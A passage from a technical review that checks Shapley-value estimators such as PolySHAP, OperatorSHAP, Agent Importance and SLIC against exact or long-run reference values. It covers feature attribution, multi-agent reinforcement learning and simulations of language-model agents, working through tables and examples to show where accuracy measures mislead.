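The clinical example for SIM-Shapley is less favourable. It uses emergency-department records to predict deaths in hospital and lists the ten most important features according to each method. For importance over the whole dataset, SAGE's list shares three features with SIM-Shapley's and four with the stable version's. The two versions of SIM-Shapley share only two, age and complicated hypertension. For the local explanations, KernelSHAP's list shares six features with each version. An emergency physician confirmed that the top-ranked features fitted medical knowledge, but lists this different can apparently all look plausible to a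 doctor. The overlap may be low because many features have nearly equal importance, so that a little noise decides which of them make the top ten, but a user would still get a different list from each method.

### Where PolySHAP's measures disagree

PolySHAP adds terms for groups of features to KernelSHAP's regression. Each term counts only when the whole group is present. PolySHAP then divides each group's coefficient equally among its features, as with the bonuses in the synthetic shapiq games.

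2-PolySHAP includes pairs of features, and 3-PolySHAP includes both pairs and triples. Each needs at least as many model evaluations as it has coefficients. With 14 features, 2-PolySHAP needs at least 105 evaluations and 3-PolySHAP at least 469. With 101 features, the minimums rise to 5,151 and 171,801, so the researchers could include only some of the triples in their larger games.

*PolySHAP* tests estimators on 30 predictions from each of 15 games, which have 8 to 101 features, with budgets of up to 20,000 evaluations. All the reference values are exact. For the image and text models, which have at most 16 players, the researchers computed them from the worths of all coalitions, most of which came from the shapiq benchmark. For tabular data, including the four games with 60 or more features, they trained random forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of ten and used TreeSHAP to compute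 the exact values for the branch-share value function.

Adding interactions usually improved mean squared error. Other methods clearly beat PolySHAP on Spearman correlation in the games with 60 or more features, although PolySHAP did very well on precision at five. *PolySHAP* suggests that the difference comes mainly from features with small attributions.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose an estimator puts the five largest features in exactly the right order and guesses the order of the rest. Precision at five is 1 however many features there are. The expected Spearman correlation with *n* features is

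$$1 - \frac{m(m^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad m = n-5,$$

which is 0.95 for 8 features, 0.74 for 14 and 0.14 for 101. The same skill at finding the important features looks excellent in a small game and nearly worthless in a large one.

This doesn't explain why the other methods ordered the small features better, which may be due to how different estimators distribute their errors. An estimator that samples feature orders gives exactly zero to a feature that never changes the prediction, and makes only a small error on a feature that changes it slightly. A regression can spread its misfit over all the features, including irrelevant ones. The six attributions of the bank's applicant are 10, 5, 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimate (11, 4, 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has a total squared error of 2 and a Spearman correlation of 1, while the estimate (9.7, 5.3, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.4) has a smaller squared error, 0.36,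 but a lower correlation, 0.77.

The regression may also have had too little data. If so, the small features are only part of the explanation. In the NHANES game, built on a health survey with 79 features, 2-PolySHAP has 3,160 coefficients, and the researchers report its error at 3,174 evaluations. A regression with almost as many coefficients as data points fits the noise along with the signal. The mean squared error of 2-PolySHAP was 0.24, compared with 0.012 for KernelSHAP, 0.0076 for sampled orders and 0.005 for a version with half the pairs. At that budget, the version with all pairs is worse on squared error as well, so the measures are consistent. In a synthetic game with 60 features, with 2,900 evaluations for 1,830 coefficients, 2-PolySHAP had less than half of KernelSHAP's error and about the same error as sampled orders.

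The reversal on Spearman also appears only when the coalitions are drawn independently. When the researchers paired each sampled coalition with its complement, PolySHAP was among the best methods on Spearman too. They also proved that, with pairing, KernelSHAP and 2-PolySHAP return identical attributions if there are enough samples to fit every pair of players. This generalises Mayer and Wüthrich's result for games with interactions between at most two players. Most current implementations pair coalitions, so with that many samples, no measure of agreement would separate the two methods for their users. KernelSHAP also works with fewer evaluations.

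### Comparing estimators at the same number of evaluations

*PolySHAP* tabulates errors that can be used to compare methods with the same budget. One of these methods, RegressionMSR, fits boosted trees to the sampled worths, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and then reuses the samples to correct for the trees' errors. The table below gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of KernelSHAP's, so a value below 1 means a lower error than KernelSHAP's. All methods use complementary pairs.

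| Game | Features | Evaluations | Sampled orders | 3-PolySHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (forest) | 12 | 1,140 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Forest fires (forest) | 13 | 1,988 | 3.3 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Images (ResNet18) | 14 | 1,590 | 5.3 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Images (vision transformer) | 16 | 4,156 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Breast cancer (forest) | 30 | 4,749 | 1.3 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
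| Correlated groups (forest) | 60 | 2,900 | 1.4 | – | 5.8 |
| NHANES (forest) | 79 | 3,174 | 1.2 | – | 0.20 |
| Crime rates (forest) | 101 | 6,188 | 1.1 | – | 1.1 |

KernelSHAP's lead over sampled orders nearly disappears as the number of features grows. The small games are also easier than their evaluation counts suggest. The bike game has 4,096 coalitions, so 1,140 evaluations cover 28% of them, whereas 4,749 evaluations of the breast-cancer game cover less than 0.001%. The researchers drew coalitions without replacement, so any of the regression methods becomes exact once the budget reaches 2ⁿ for a game with n features. They tested budgets up to that point for games with up to 14 features.

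At the tabulated budgets, 3-PolySHAP beats RegressionMSR on every forest with up to 15 features, although all the tabular models are forests and *PolySHAP* points out that a method that fits trees, as RegressionMSR does, should have an advantage on them. Among the forests with enough evaluations to fit triples, 3-PolySHAP fails to beat RegressionMSR only on the breast-cancer game, where the 4,749 evaluations barely exceed its 4,525 coefficients. It also loses on all four of the image and text models in the table of errors. A likely reason is that the small forests have fewer interactions among more than three or four features than the neural networks do. The two groups also use different ways of filling in absent features, so the model may not be the only cause.

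Pairing can matter as much as the choice of method. It reduced KernelSHAP's error from 0.84 to 0.04 on the bike data and from 3.5 to 0.57 on the crime data. With pairing, KernelSHAP had a lower error than sampled orders in all 14 tabulated games, but without it, sampled orders had the lower error in four, three of which had at least 60 features. The result of a published comparison between these two estimators can therefore depend on whether they use pairing, and readers should check that both do.

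### A thousand players

Stiller and colleagues tested much larger games. They explain neural operators, networks that learn to solve the equations of a physical system and accept measurements on any grid. The players are the grid points, so a finer grid means more players. Their method, OperatorSHAP, uses a second network to output a continuous map of attributions in one pass. During training, this network receives an input and a random region, and learns to make the integral of its map over that region match the change in the model's output when the region is switched from a baseline to its actual values. Integrating the map over the area around each grid point gives that point's attribution, so the same trained network works at all resolutions.

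The tests use ten datasets on regular grids and two on irregular meshes. The reference is the exact Shapley values for grids with up to 16 points and a long run of RegressionMSR for finer grids, with 300,000 evaluations per explanation in nearly all cases. KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR were allowed twice as many evaluations as there were players, with a minimum of 1,024. The comparison also included integrated gradients, with 50 steps along its path. The following medians are over 30 inputs, with three output points explained for each. Burgers' equation describes a simple one-dimensional flow, and the shallow-water equations describe waves on a surface.

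| Pearson correlation with the long run | Players | KernelSHAP | RegressionMSR | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 64 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Burgers | 256 | 0.946 | 0.596 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Burgers | 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.958 | 0.900 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.729 | 0.996 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.927 | 0.850 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
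| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.136 | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.923 |

KernelSHAP's poor result at 1,024 players reflects its budget as much as the size of the game. It gets 1,024 evaluations for both 64 and 256 players and 2,048 for 1,024 players, so the budget falls from 16 evaluations per player to four and then two. Its normalised error on Burgers' equation rises from 0.05 to 0.32 and then to 28, which is far worse than giving every player zero. The last jump is simple to explain if the implementation pairs each coalition with its complement. Because the total is fixed, the attributions inside a coalition determine the sum outside it, so each pair supplies only one condition on an additive fit. The 2,048 evaluations then supply 1,024 conditions for 1,024 unknown attributions, as happens with 2-PolySHAP on the NHANES data. A few thousand more evaluations might have given KernelSHAP a very different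 score.

OperatorSHAP needs no such budget for each explanation, but training it takes a lot of computation. Stiller and colleagues estimate that it saves computation overall only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it replaces. Someone who wants a hundred explanations would do better to use the same computation for longer runs of RegressionMSR. The comparison in the table better suits a weather service that attaches an explanation to every forecast.

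The method that does best also depends on the output being explained. Stiller and colleagues repeated the tests with a yes-or-no output, which is 1 if the prediction is closer to its actual value than to its value for the baseline input. With 256 players on Burgers' equation, KernelSHAP's correlation fell from 0.946 to 0.193 and RegressionMSR's from 0.596 to 0.178, while OperatorSHAP's stayed at 0.975. Integrated gradients, the best method for the original output, gives every player zero for the yes-or-no output. Stiller and colleagues note that it did well on many of the original tests because those games are close to additive. On airflow around a cylinder, measured on an irregular mesh with 64 players, the classical estimators were ahead. For the original output, KernelSHAP's correlation was 0.991 and OperatorSHAP's was 0.946.

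Two of the equations allow a check without any estimator, because their true solutions are linear and the attributions have a formula. For the spread of heat, the attributions should form a bump around the point whose temperature is being explained, scaled by the starting temperatures. OperatorSHAP's map matched this pattern. For a substance carried by a steady current, all the credit should go to the single point the substance came from. OperatorSHAP put credit there, but in one version the highest peak was at the point being explained.

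Stiller and colleagues trace this peak to the model's internal shortcuts, which pass the value at a point directly to the output at the same point. The explanation may then correctly describe an imperfect model. If so, comparing it with the formula would wrongly count the peak as an error. The formula describes the physics, so it is an exact reference for the model only if the model has learned the physics exactly.

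### What changes the ranking of methods

The next table collects the tests. Budgets are for one explanation and exclude training.

| Method | Model and data | Players | Reference | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSHAP, cheapest version | Classifiers of simulated graphs and brain networks | 8 and 10 | Exact | Two marginal contributions per player | Correlation above 0.95; median 0.997 on brain networks |
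| ViaSHAP, first KAN | Networks for 25 tabular datasets | Varies; 5 in Pollen | Long KernelSHAP runs | One pass | Cosine 0.93 on Adult, 0.47 on MC1 |
| SIM-Shapley, whole dataset | Boosted trees and a neural network, 4 tabular datasets | Varies | Ordinary SAGE runs | Until converged | Pearson 0.95 to 0.996 |
| SIM-Shapley, single predictions | Same | Varies | Ordinary KernelSHAP runs | Until converged | Pearson 0.91 to 0.98 |
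| 3-PolySHAP, paired | Forests, image and text models | 8 to 30 | Exact | Up to 20,000 evaluations | Squared error from 1.2 to about 11,000 times lower than KernelSHAP's at tabulated budgets |
| PolySHAP, unpaired | Forests | 60 to 101 | Exact, from TreeSHAP | Up to 20,000 evaluations | Very good precision at five; Spearman below other methods |
| OperatorSHAP | Neural operators, Burgers and shallow water | 64 to 1,024 | Long RegressionMSR runs | One pass | Pearson 0.90 to 0.996; normalised error 0.09 to 0.53 |
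| KernelSHAP | Same | 64 to 1,024 | Same | 1,024 to 2,048 evaluations | Pearson 0.05 to 0.999; normalised error 0.05 to 28 |

Figures in the results column can be compared only within the same test. Fan and colleagues' 0.95 and OperatorSHAP's 0.95 would mean different things even if both references were exact, because the games and the spread of the attributions differ. Within a test, several comparisons depend on the measure. In the shallow-water test with 1,024 players, for example, OperatorSHAP has the highest Pearson correlation, 0.923 compared with 0.910 for RegressionMSR, but RegressionMSR has the lower normalised error, 0.42 compared with 0.53. The choice between mean and median can also affect the comparison. On the crime data, KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR have nearly the same mean squared error over the 30 predictions, 0.57 and 0.60, but their medians are 0.19 and 0.33, so KernelSHAP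 is clearly better on a typical prediction.

There is less evidence on dependence between features. *PolySHAP* includes experiments on two synthetic datasets with 60 features each, one with correlated groups and one with independent features. With pairing, RegressionMSR's error was 1.2 times KernelSHAP's on the independent features and 5.8 times on the correlated groups, while sampled orders were somewhat less accurate than KernelSHAP on both. RegressionMSR was therefore more accurate than sampled orders on the independent features but less accurate on the correlated groups. *PolySHAP* attributes this to the boosted trees struggling to approximate the game with correlated groups. Correlation itself may have little to do with it, because the two datasets also come from different functions.

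When an estimator takes only the worths of coalitions as input, correlations between features can affect it only by changing those worths, for example by leading the model to learn different interactions. Dependence between features matters much more when a method also has to estimate the worths, as in the experiments by Olsen and colleagues. None of the four recent tests varied the strength of the correlation while keeping the function fixed, which would be the natural way to find out whether correlation changes the ranking of estimators.

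The tests in the table also differ in their reference values. GraphSHAP and PolySHAP use exact values, as does OperatorSHAP on grids with at most 16 points. ViaSHAP uses estimates from long runs, as does OperatorSHAP on finer grids, and SIM-Shapley uses estimates from runs of ordinary length. None of the tests in the table compares estimates with a neural network's exact Shapley values for more than 16 players, although people most need an estimator for large networks.

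## Multi-agent tests against exact Shapley values and individual rewards

Teams of learning agents are usually small enough for exact Shapley values, and some also have individual rewards, a second reference that feature attributions lack. Researchers often train every agent on the team's total reward, but the simulator may still record which robot delivered a shelf or which hunter caught the prey. Researchers can then compare these individual rewards with the output of an attribution method that received only the team reward.

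An individual reward only records which agent triggered an event. If one hunter drives the prey into a corner and another catches it, the second gets the whole reward, even though it might have failed alone. But individual rewards have the advantage that they can be calculated without deciding what the team would have done if an agent were absent. Shapley values require that decision, and it has a large effect on the result.

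### Three predators and one prey

*Collective eXplainable AI* tested sampled Shapley values on a game in which three predators chase a faster prey. The researchers trained five models with the same settings. For each predator, they drew 1,000 coalitions, ran one episode with the predator and one without it, and averaged the differences in team reward. To get reference values, they ran 1,000 episodes for each coalition and put the average rewards into Shapley's formula. The two sets differed by 5% on average.

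With three players, computing the exact values takes 8,000 episodes (1,000 for each of eight coalitions), little more than the 6,000 used to sample the values for three predators. Episodes vary at random, so the "exact" values are noisy too, and that noise may account for some of the 5%.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. The sampled values of the two faster predators differed from the reference by 8% on average, and those of the slowest by 53%. The slowest predator's true value was close to zero, which inflates any relative error. In both experiments, ranking the predators by Shapley value gave the same order as ranking them by how many times each caught the prey over 10,000 episodes.

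The researchers also applied the method to six agents that harvest apples. One agent had a value near zero. When they took it off the map, the team still earned about 450 units of reward, which they saw as support for the low value. This is weak support because removing one agent from the full team tests only one of its marginal contributions. In the three-player game, for example, the team earns 5 with or without player 1, even though player 1's Shapley value is 2.

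### Stand-ins for an absent agent

Most simulators can't remove an agent during a run, so its actions have to be replaced. *Collective eXplainable AI* compares three replacements: doing nothing, taking random actions, and copying the action of a randomly chosen agent who is present. Each defines a different value function, so each has its own exact Shapley values.

In the harvesting game, Shapley values computed with idle stand-ins for missing agents differed from those computed with random actions by 73.1 reward units on average. Values computed with random and copied actions differed by 20.5 units. If the six agents' values add up to the team's 450, the average value is 75, so switching from idle to random stand-ins changes a value by almost as much as the average value. The 5% difference between sampled and enumerated values in the predator game is small by comparison.

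The researchers recommend idle stand-ins, arguing that agents moving at random hit the borders or strip trees bare, and that the resulting losses lower the Shapley values. But harmful stand-ins should raise the values. By efficiency, the values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up only of stand-ins, so the total rises when stand-ins do damage. The lower values suggest instead that random movers sometimes pick apples, so a trained agent adds less by replacing one. Idle agents may still be the more natural choice, but the experiment doesn't show that they bring the values closer to a true contribution.

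### Shapley or Banzhaf

Another open question about the same experiment is how the researchers drew the coalitions. Shapley's formula gives each coalition size the same total weight. If one instead draws every coalition of the other players with equal probability and averages the marginal contributions, the result converges to the Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s for measuring voting power:

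$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*Collective eXplainable AI* describes a coalition only as a "random subset" of the agents, and its pseudocode doesn't define the function that draws one. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* describes the same method as drawing from all possible coalitions that exclude agent *i*, which seems to mean that each coalition is equally likely.

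The bonus games from the shapiq benchmark show how much this matters, because any game is a sum of such bonuses. Each member of a group of *k* players receives 1/*k* of the group's bonus under Shapley and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ under Banzhaf. These shares are equal for groups of one or two, but for a group of three they are 1/3 and 1/4.

With three predators, the only group of three contains all of them, so uniform sampling lowers every predator's value by the same amount, 1/12 of that group's bonus. The ranking and the Pearson correlation stay the same, so neither could reveal the mistake. The percentage error could, but the effect would be small. If the group's bonus were 10% of the team's reward, the shift would be 2.5% of an average predator's value, well within the reported 5%.

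The difference can be much larger with six harvesters. If they earned a reward only when all six took part, each would get 1/6 of it under Shapley and 1/32 under Banzhaf. The researchers report no exact values for this game. Their sampled values for five agents took about ten hours at 1,000 episodes an hour, so running 1,000 episodes for each of the 32 coalitions would have taken about 32 hours. A simpler check is to add up the sampled values, because Shapley values must sum to the full team's reward minus that of a fully idle team, while Banzhaf values generally don't.

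### How Agent Importance works

Agent Importance replaces the average over coalitions with a single comparison per agent. At every time step *t*, it takes the team reward and subtracts the reward the team would have received with agent *i* idle. It then averages over the *T* time steps of an evaluation:

$$\text{Importance}_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r^t-r^t_{-i}\bigr)$$

Each term is a difference reward. To obtain *r*ᵗ₋ᵢ, the researchers copy the simulator once for each agent before every step. The original simulator carries out the agents' chosen actions, and each copy carries out the same actions except that a different agent does nothing. The evaluation then continues from the original.

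An agent is therefore idle for only one step, starting from a situation it helped create. A warehouse robot may need dozens of steps to fetch a shelf, but the team loses a reward only if the robot idles at the moment of delivery. In the predator experiments, by contrast, an absent agent was inactive for a whole episode. The Shapley values in the Agent Importance study apparently also divide the reward of each step, since the researchers report the time needed to compute the values per step.

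The main tests use two environments that record individual rewards. In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least its level. Positions and levels change at random with each episode. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots bring requested shelves to a goal and receive a reward only for a delivery. Each robot sees only the 3×3 area around it.

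The researchers trained teams with five learning algorithms on seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks, with ten runs each. They evaluated the teams 201 times during training, using 32 episodes each time. For each agent separately, they computed the Pearson correlations between Agent Importance, the Shapley value and the individual reward. Averaged over runs, algorithms, tasks and agents, the correlation between Agent Importance and the Shapley value was 0.97 for teams of two and 0.96 for teams of three and four. A single agent's correlation has to be calculated over time, so part of it can come from both measures rising during training.

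### Why the correlation can be high when the division is wrong

In the three-player game, the difference rewards (0, 0, 1) have a correlation of −1 with the Shapley values. This exact game can occur under the foraging rules. If two agents of level 4 collect a food of level 4 together while a third agent of level 1 collects a food of level 1, either strong agent could have collected the level 4 food alone, so both get a difference reward of 0.

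When agents need each other, difference rewards instead add up to more than the team earned. Suppose agents of levels 1 and 2 collect a food of level 3, and the team earns 3. Neither agent can collect it alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Removing either agent would reduce the team's earnings to 0, so each difference reward is 3, for a total of 6.

The individual rewards depend on the simulator's rule. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* describes an agent's reward as the food's level "divided by their level". Taken literally, this gives 3 to the weaker agent and 1.5 to the stronger. A split proportional to level, which gives them 1 and 2, fits the rest of the paper better because the paper treats higher-level agents as contributing more. Under either rule, the individual rewards differ from the Shapley values.

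| Who collects the food | Individual rewards, split by level | Shapley values | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent of level 3, food of level 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agents of levels 1 and 2, food of level 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |
| Two agents of level 4, food of level 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

A correlation over time can be perfect despite all of these discrepancies. Suppose agents of levels 1 and 2 always collect level-3 food together, and do so *c* times in an evaluation. Their individual rewards are (*c*, 2*c*), their Shapley values (1.5*c*, 1.5*c*) and their difference rewards (3*c*, 3*c*). As *c* changes over training, each agent's three scores change in exact proportion, so every correlation between them is 1. Yet the two agents' contributions are unequal when measured by individual reward and equal when measured by the other two scores, and the difference rewards are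 twice the Shapley values.

This is close to how the two-agent foraging tasks work. In both, the researchers set the level of every food to the sum of the agents' levels, so neither agent can collect anything alone. If the Shapley reference also uses idle agents, each difference reward is twice the Shapley value at every step, and the correlation is 1 however the agents behave. The only other two-agent task in the main experiments is in the warehouse.

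Warehouse tasks are also a weak test. When a single robot delivers a shelf at some step, the individual reward, the Shapley value and the difference reward all give that robot full credit, unless another robot would have blocked it by idling. The larger foraging tasks are a better test because agents can collect some food alone, need help with other food, and sometimes help when they aren't needed. The average correlation of 0.96 for three agents comes entirely from such tasks. This high correlation suggests that unnecessary help was fairly rare. That makes sense for trained agents, since a team usually earns more if the spare agent goes after other food.

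The researchers use Agent Importance mainly to compare agents with one another, which requires more than a correct trend for each agent. For example, they ask why the learning algorithm MAA2C beats MAPPO at foraging but loses to it in the warehouse. The importance scores of the MAA2C agents are closer together at the end of training, and the researchers conclude that these agents contribute more equally. But joint collection gives agents equal difference rewards even when their levels are 1 and 2. The narrower spread may therefore reflect more frequent joint work, with the stronger agents still doing most of that work as measured by individual rewards. The comparison also relies on plots from only one training run per algorithm.

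### Agents with fixed levels

One experiment does compare agents directly. The researchers fixed the levels of three agents at 1, 2 and 3 and expected their importance to follow the same order. All five algorithms produced that order, both when the agents shared one neural network and when each had its own. Food levels varied at random between 1 and 6 in one version of the task and were always 3 in the other.

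With random food levels, the test is easier than it looks. Suppose all three agents gather around every piece of food and the team earns its level. Working through the six possible food levels gives these averages:

| Agent's level | Individual reward, split by level | Shapley value | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

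Averaging over the six food levels hides errors at individual levels. The individual rewards equal the Shapley values exactly on average but differ from them at every level. The difference rewards have a correlation of 0.998 with both, but they add up to 5.33 when the team earns only 3.5. For a single food of level 4, the Shapley values are (0.67, 0.67, 2.67) and the difference rewards are (0, 0, 4).

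If the agents behaved the same way with every food at level 3, the test would fail. Any two of the three agents can collect such food, so all the difference rewards would be 0, while the Shapley values would be (0.5, 0.5, 2). Agent Importance still produced the right order in this version, so the trained agents must often have collected food in smaller groups, such as the strongest agent alone. The success therefore depends on how these teams behaved, and a team whose members crowd around the same food could get very different scores.

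### Rankings when most rewards are zero

The researchers also checked how often each score gave agents the same rank as their individual rewards did. In a foraging task and a warehouse task with four agents, both scores usually matched the reward ranks, and the Shapley value was somewhat more consistent than Agent Importance.

In the warehouse, the agreement was high for the three algorithms whose robots mostly failed and lower for the two whose robots succeeded. On a scale where 1 is best, the unsuccessful algorithms had average returns of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.13, and the successful ones 0.41 and 0.83. For the successful teams, even the Shapley value's agreement with the individual rewards sometimes fell below 90%. The paper suggests that rare rewards put many zeros into the data, and that these zeros cause the errors.

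Agreement was highest for the teams that failed, which also have the most zeros. If no robot delivers anything during an evaluation, every robot has an individual reward of 0, and normally an importance and a Shapley value of 0 too. Software that breaks ties by list order then produces three identical rankings, so the zeros probably explain the high agreement. Once the robots start to deliver shelves, small differences can change the order, because the robots have identical abilities and make similar numbers of deliveries. A fairer figure would leave out evaluations in which all the individual rewards are equal.

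SMAClite, a simplified version of a combat game based on StarCraft, records no individual rewards, so the researchers treated the Shapley value as the truth. With three agents of the same type, Agent Importance and the Shapley value gave nearly identical rankings. In a mixed team of five, agreement was about 90% for two agents of the same type and close to 100% for the other three. The paper attributes the lower agreement to the fact that Agent Importance is calculated only from the full team and can therefore fail to distinguish similar agents. This is plausible, but without individual rewards the experiment can't show which score ranked these agents better.

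### When both scores use the same idle agent

The paper doesn't state what absent agents did when the researchers computed the Shapley values. It mentions that few simulators can remove an agent, so the absent agents were probably idle, as they are in Agent Importance. In that case, the correlation between the two scores can't show whether an idle agent is a good substitute for an absent one.

Suppose robot A is standing in a corridor. It moves out of the way, and robot B delivers a shelf worth 1. If A had idled, it would have blocked B, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each and the difference rewards are 1 each. If A had not been in the warehouse, B would still have delivered the shelf, and both methods would give B all the credit. When an idle robot stands in for an absent one, the two methods therefore agree in crediting A for getting out of the way, but both are wrong if the question is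 what A contributed by being there.

The individual rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B whichever stand-in is used, so a comparison with them could expose the problem. This makes them more useful here than the Shapley values, even though they don't measure indirect help. The paper acknowledges that idle agents can obstruct others, and recommends simulators in which agents can actually be removed. A direct test would compute the Shapley values twice in such a simulator, once by idling agents and once by removing them, and correlate Agent Importance with both.

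### Computing time

Agent Importance is much faster than enumeration. The next table gives the time for one step of the foraging game, averaged over three runs.

| Agents | Ordinary step | With Agent Importance | With exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 s | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |
| 4 | 0.002 s | 0.012 s | 0.031 s |
| 10 | 0.004 s | 0.039 s | 3.5 s |
| 20 | 0.009 s | 0.17 s | 2.2 hours |
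| 50 | 0.040 s | 1.7 s | Not completed |

With 20 agents, the exact calculation takes about 7.7 milliseconds for each of the 1,048,576 coalitions, nearly as long as an ordinary step. Agent Importance with 50 agents takes about 42 times as long as an ordinary step. The correlations come only from teams of at most four agents, for which the exact values took only 0.03 seconds. These tests don't show whether Agent Importance resembles the Shapley value in a team of 50, where many more agents can overlap or interfere with each other.

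Enumeration is also the slowest possible baseline. A faster alternative is to draw one random order of the agents at each time step and activate them one after another in copies of the simulator. This requires *n* copies for *n* agents, as Agent Importance does. The result from any single step would be crude, but the average over many steps would be an unbiased estimate of the average Shapley value. For example, when agents of levels 1 and 2 need each other to collect a food worth 3, whichever comes second in the order is credited with all 3. After 100 such collections, each agent's average would be about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.15. Agent Importance would give each agent 3 every time, with no noise but an error of 1.5. The study doesn't include this comparison, which would show whether Agent Importance needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

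### Simulated economies run by language models

Recent tests apply the same methods to agents driven by large language models. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulate such agents working and spending money, trading shares, or posting on a social network, to find which decisions led to an extreme event such as a market crash. Each action is a player, so an agent that acts in five time steps counts as five players. A coalition's worth is the risk at the end of the simulation when the coalition's actions are kept and all others are replaced with safe ones. In the market, the safe action is to hold one's shares. In the economy, it is to work and spend 80% of one's money.

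Tang and colleagues estimated the Shapley values by sampling complete orderings of the actions, which gives coalitions the right weights and avoids the Banzhaf problem. They checked the estimates on a case with four agents and five time steps, which has 20 players and about a million coalitions. They could enumerate all of these because replaying recorded actions requires no new answers from the language model. The ranges below cover five language models, each averaged over ten runs.

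| Cosine similarity with exact values | 10 orders | 100 orders | 1,000 orders | 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.931–0.976 | 0.972–0.986 | 0.991–0.997 | 0.995–0.999 |
| Financial market | 0.663–0.969 | 0.950–0.996 | 0.995–0.999 | 0.999–1.000 |

Tang and colleagues chose 1,000 orders for their main experiments because the cosine similarity is then typically above 0.99. The estimates are less precise than this suggests. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, a cosine similarity of 0.991 corresponds to a normalised error of about 0.14.

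The economy results also improve more slowly than sampling theory predicts. The squared error of the estimates should be inversely proportional to the number of sampled orders, and the gap between the cosine and 1 should be too when errors are small. The market results roughly fit this. For agents using Llama-3.1-8B, the gap falls from 0.050 at 100 orders to 0.005 at 1,000. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, it falls from 0.027 at 100 orders to 0.005 at 10,000, where theory predicts about 0.0003. A few rare orders may produce very large contributions that small samples miss. Or the simulated economy may contain random elements, which would make the "exact" values noisy too.

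The main experiments are far larger than the comparison with exact values, averaging about 340 actions per run in the economy, 270 in the market and 410 in the social network. The social network wasn't part of that comparison. Tang and colleagues replaced the ten highest-attributed actions with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. With GPT-4o mini, the risk fell by 45% in the economy and 60% in the market, compared with 8% and 1% when the replaced actions were chosen at random. This shows that the method finds influential actions in runs of realistic length, but not that it gives each action an accurate share of the risk.

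The estimate, the reference and the deletion test all use the same safe actions and recorded behaviour. A trader who sold in panic during the original crash sells again in the replay, even if the other traders' safe actions have kept prices stable. The cosine similarity therefore can't show how the Shapley values would change if traders could respond to the calmer market.

### A medical team built to avoid interactions

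*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents SLIC, a method designed to avoid running coalitions by using the transcript of a single run. A language model traces which statements in the final answer depend on which earlier statements. SLIC then works out which groups of agents would have been enough to support each point and computes Shapley values from these groups.

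The test uses 50 medical questions and three agents that work on separate parts of each question. Another language model scores the combined answer against a list of criteria, each worth a positive or negative number of points. Three agents form only seven non-empty coalitions, so Jiang and colleagues could score them all and compute exact Shapley values. They compared SLIC with leave-one-out and with a language model that judges the contributions directly. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences from the exact values, in points. The last two columns come from an extension to four agents.

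| Method | Kendall, 3 agents | Error, 3 agents | Kendall, 4 agents | Error, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.814 | 6.6 | 0.665 | 5.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.1 | 0.443 | 14.4 |
| Direct judgement | 0.479 | 12.9 | 0.499 | 7.5 |

For three agents, SLIC needed about 14 language model calls per question, compared with 96 for the exact values. Jiang and colleagues prove that SLIC's values equal the ordinary Shapley values under certain conditions, provided SLIC has recovered the correct logic from the transcript. They designed the workflow to meet these conditions, with separate tasks and no interaction effects when the answers are combined.

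The leave-one-out result shows that the design didn't remove all interactions. Without them, leave-one-out would match the Shapley values exactly, as it does for linear models. In one case, the exact values are (3, 11, 0) and leave-one-out gives (0, 8, 0). The first two agents evidently made the same point despite having separate tasks, since these values would result if both covered the same criteria worth 6 points and the second agent alone earned another 8.

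In another case of such overlap, two agents both identified a tropical skin disease, which earned the team 7 points. Their Shapley values are 3.5 each, but SLIC recognised only the first agent's diagnosis and gave it all 7 points, a combined error of 7 points on a single criterion. The overlap makes the experiment more informative than a test on a workflow without interactions, where leave-one-out would suffice to compute the Shapley values.

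Some of the disagreement may also come from the language model that scores the answers. Jiang and colleagues had it score 206 criteria from 15 cases three times each, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. For 46 of them, the three verdicts differed on at least one coalition's answer. They excluded criteria with unstable verdicts from the main analysis, so the correlation of 0.814 applies only to criteria the model scored consistently.

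## When the reference is itself an estimate

No one can enumerate all the coalitions of 200 image patches or a thousand training examples, so researchers run a sampling estimator for a very long time and treat the result as the truth. This reference has its own errors. Errors unrelated to those of the method under test make the method look worse than it is, while shared errors make it look better.

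### Making a long-run reference

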